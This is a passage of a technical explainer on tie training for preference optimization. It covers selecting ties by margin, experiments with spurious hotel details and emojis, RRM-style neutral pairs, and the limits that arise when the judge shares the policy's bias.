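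Calculating that second factor requires the curvature of the loss, which is expensive to estimate for a language model. The margin requires only the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to the two answers. If the spurious differences in ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the clear pairs, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to

m · tanh(m/2).

By this formula, a tie with a margin of 4 is worth about eight times as much as one with a margin of 1, although its push is only twice as strong. The benefit grows faster than the push because a large margin also suggests that the tie is aligned with the policy's existing bias. The simple rule is to train on clear pairs first, measure the margin of every candidate tie, and keep the ones with the largest absolute margins.

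In the log-linear simulations, the derived values predicted the effect of single ties with a relative error of 4.2%. A hundred ties chosen by margin improved reversed accuracy as much as about 300 chosen at random.

The language-model tests again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 5,000 clear pairs and 2,000 candidate ties. In the hotel task, the researchers made each tie by copying a hotel's profile and replacing its seven spurious details with those of another hotel. For example, a tie might compare a Holiday Inn that has 130 employees with a copy that has 46, at the same price and distance. The second task paired a safe answer with a harmful one. The safe answer usually contained more blue-diamond emojis, and a tie compared it with the same text with the emojis removed.

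The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, removed | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 73.4% | not listed | 71.1% |
| 500, chosen at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500, largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

The hotel scores cannot be compared with those of the earlier experiment, because the pairs are different and were built differently. In this version, a hotel's value also includes a random component that its profile does not show, and the spurious details track the total value. During training, these details therefore provide real information about which hotel is better, which is one of the conditions under which a policy should learn to use them.

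Choosing by margin did as well as the more compute-intensive calculation on hotels and better on emojis. A single run with Qwen3-4B, a larger model from another family, gave similar results. With 500 ties, reversed accuracy on hotels was 62.6% for the largest margins and 27.2% for a random choice. On emojis, it was 71.1% and 63.4%, respectively.

The effect of adding ties also depends on which model training starts from. For the results in the table, the researchers started again from the original model and trained on clear pairs and ties together. When they instead continued from the model already trained on clear pairs, accuracy improved but the reliance remained. With all 2,000 hotel ties, the average squared margin between equal hotels rose from 27.4 to 32.8 after continued training, but was 0.48 after fresh training. These figures correspond to typical margins of 5.2, 5.7 and 0.7.

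Selecting by margin may work only because all these ties were equal by construction. Among ties that people judged by eye, the pairs with the largest margins could include many in which one answer is better and the judge missed it. Keeping those pairs would train the policy to ignore a real difference.

### Ties built from other prompts

Replacing spurious details requires knowing which details are spurious. *RRM* (2024), on robust reward model training, avoids this requirement. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, the method takes two answers written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. For example, if the prompt asks how to proof bread dough, an answer about tax returns and an answer about football are equally useless. Because they are labeled a tie even when one is longer or has more bullet points, the reward model learns not to reward such features by themselves.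 RRM gives these neutral pairs a soft label instead of a random winner.

In one *RRM* experiment, the researchers added artificial features to the training data by putting a tenth of the preferred answers in bold and then adding an emoji to a tenth. They trained an ordinary and a robust reward model on this data. They then generated answers with Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google language model, added the emoji to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and had each reward model pick the best of several. The emoji affected the robust model's choices less.

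The theory behind tie training does not cover neutral pairs, because two answers to different prompts also differ in causal features. For example, an answer about tax may be accurate and an answer about football full of mistakes, so training on a tie between them also affects the weight on accuracy. A large network could learn that accuracy matters only when an answer is relevant, but a log-linear model whose features describe accuracy alone could not. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves a direct comparison of the two kinds of tie to future work.

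### Why ties lowered scores in ordinary DPO

Chen and colleagues found that adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered its task scores, which seems to contradict these results. But they picked a winner for every tied pair, such as the translation with the slightly higher metric score, and they tested on the same kind of data they trained on, where a spurious feature still helps.

Tie training can lower scores on such data too. In *Selective Tie Learning*, accuracy on the original distribution fell when all the ties were included, from 96.1% to 92.6% on emojis and from 86.0% to 84.2% in the log-linear simulation, but not on hotels. A policy should lose some accuracy when it stops using a feature that predicts the winner. In translation, a policy that learned to exploit a quirk of the metric would score well on that metric, and training on ties would remove part of that advantage.

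The existing runs provide limited evidence about the effect of the labels. The DPO-D runs on summaries can be treated as ordinary DPO with ties labelled both ways, with their β values of 0.1 and 0.2 corresponding to 0.05 and 0.1 in the forced-label runs. Labelling both ways gave win rates of 71.5% and 66.0%, compared with 63.3% and 57.4% for forced labels. However, the policies trained with both labels also moved further from the reference. At similar KL values of 39 and 35, the win rates differ by less than three points, which could be chance.

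Training on forced labels may also be more similar to tie training than it looks. If the policy cannot predict the winners from the text, they are effectively random, and the remaining difference would be noise. Labelling each pair both ways removes that noise when the margin is zero.

An experiment to separate these causes would use one set of clear pairs and one set of ties. It would train models with ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone, and then with the ties added and labelled in one of three ways, preferring the slightly higher-scoring answer, preferring a random answer, or including each tie in both directions. It would evaluate each model on an ordinary test and on one where the usual correlation is reversed, such as translations where the shorter version is better. The runs would need to cover several values of β and use the same number of updates.

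If biased labels caused the drop in the ordinary score, only the first labelling would lower it. If noise caused the drop, random winners would also lower the score, but labelling each pair both ways would not. If the drop came from giving up a useful spurious feature, all three labellings could lower the ordinary score, and balanced labels should raise the reversed score.

### When the judge shares the bias

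A weakness of this method is that it relies on a judge to decide which answers are equally good. A judge who is impressed by length will call a tie between a short, accurate answer and a long one with a mistake. Labeling the pair at random does not correct this, because the error is in which pairs were called ties.

In the two-feature example, suppose the judge values a unit of length as much as b units of accuracy. In the pairs that this judge calls ties, the longer answer is less accurate by b for every unit of extra length. Training pulls the margins of those pairs towards zero, and they reach zero when w_l = b · w_a. The ties therefore move the policy's ratio w_l/w_a towards b. The policy in the example started with a ratio of 0.5, so ties from a judge with b = 0.1 would reduce its reliance on length, while ties from a judge with b = 0.8 would increase it.

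The developers of tie training accept this limit. They say the method is meant for policies that learn the wrong features from good labels, not for repairing labels that reward the wrong thing. It can still help if the ties are judged more carefully than the original preferences. Suppose hurried raters labelled the clear pairs, and experts who check every claim identified the ties. Training on those ties can reduce the policy's reliance on whatever fooled the raters, unless it also fooled the experts.

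They also argue that a random label is safer than asking the judge to name a slight winner. When two answers are almost equal, a small bias can decide the choice, so the judge would tend to pick the longer or more flattering answer. The calculation with uneven labels supports this, since a 60% lean among the ties was enough to cancel their whole benefit.

The hotel and emoji experiments don't test the objection, because the researchers knew which features were spurious and used that knowledge to build or select the ties. A test would need ties chosen by people or by a language model with a known bias, and clear pairs labelled by a judge with a larger bias.
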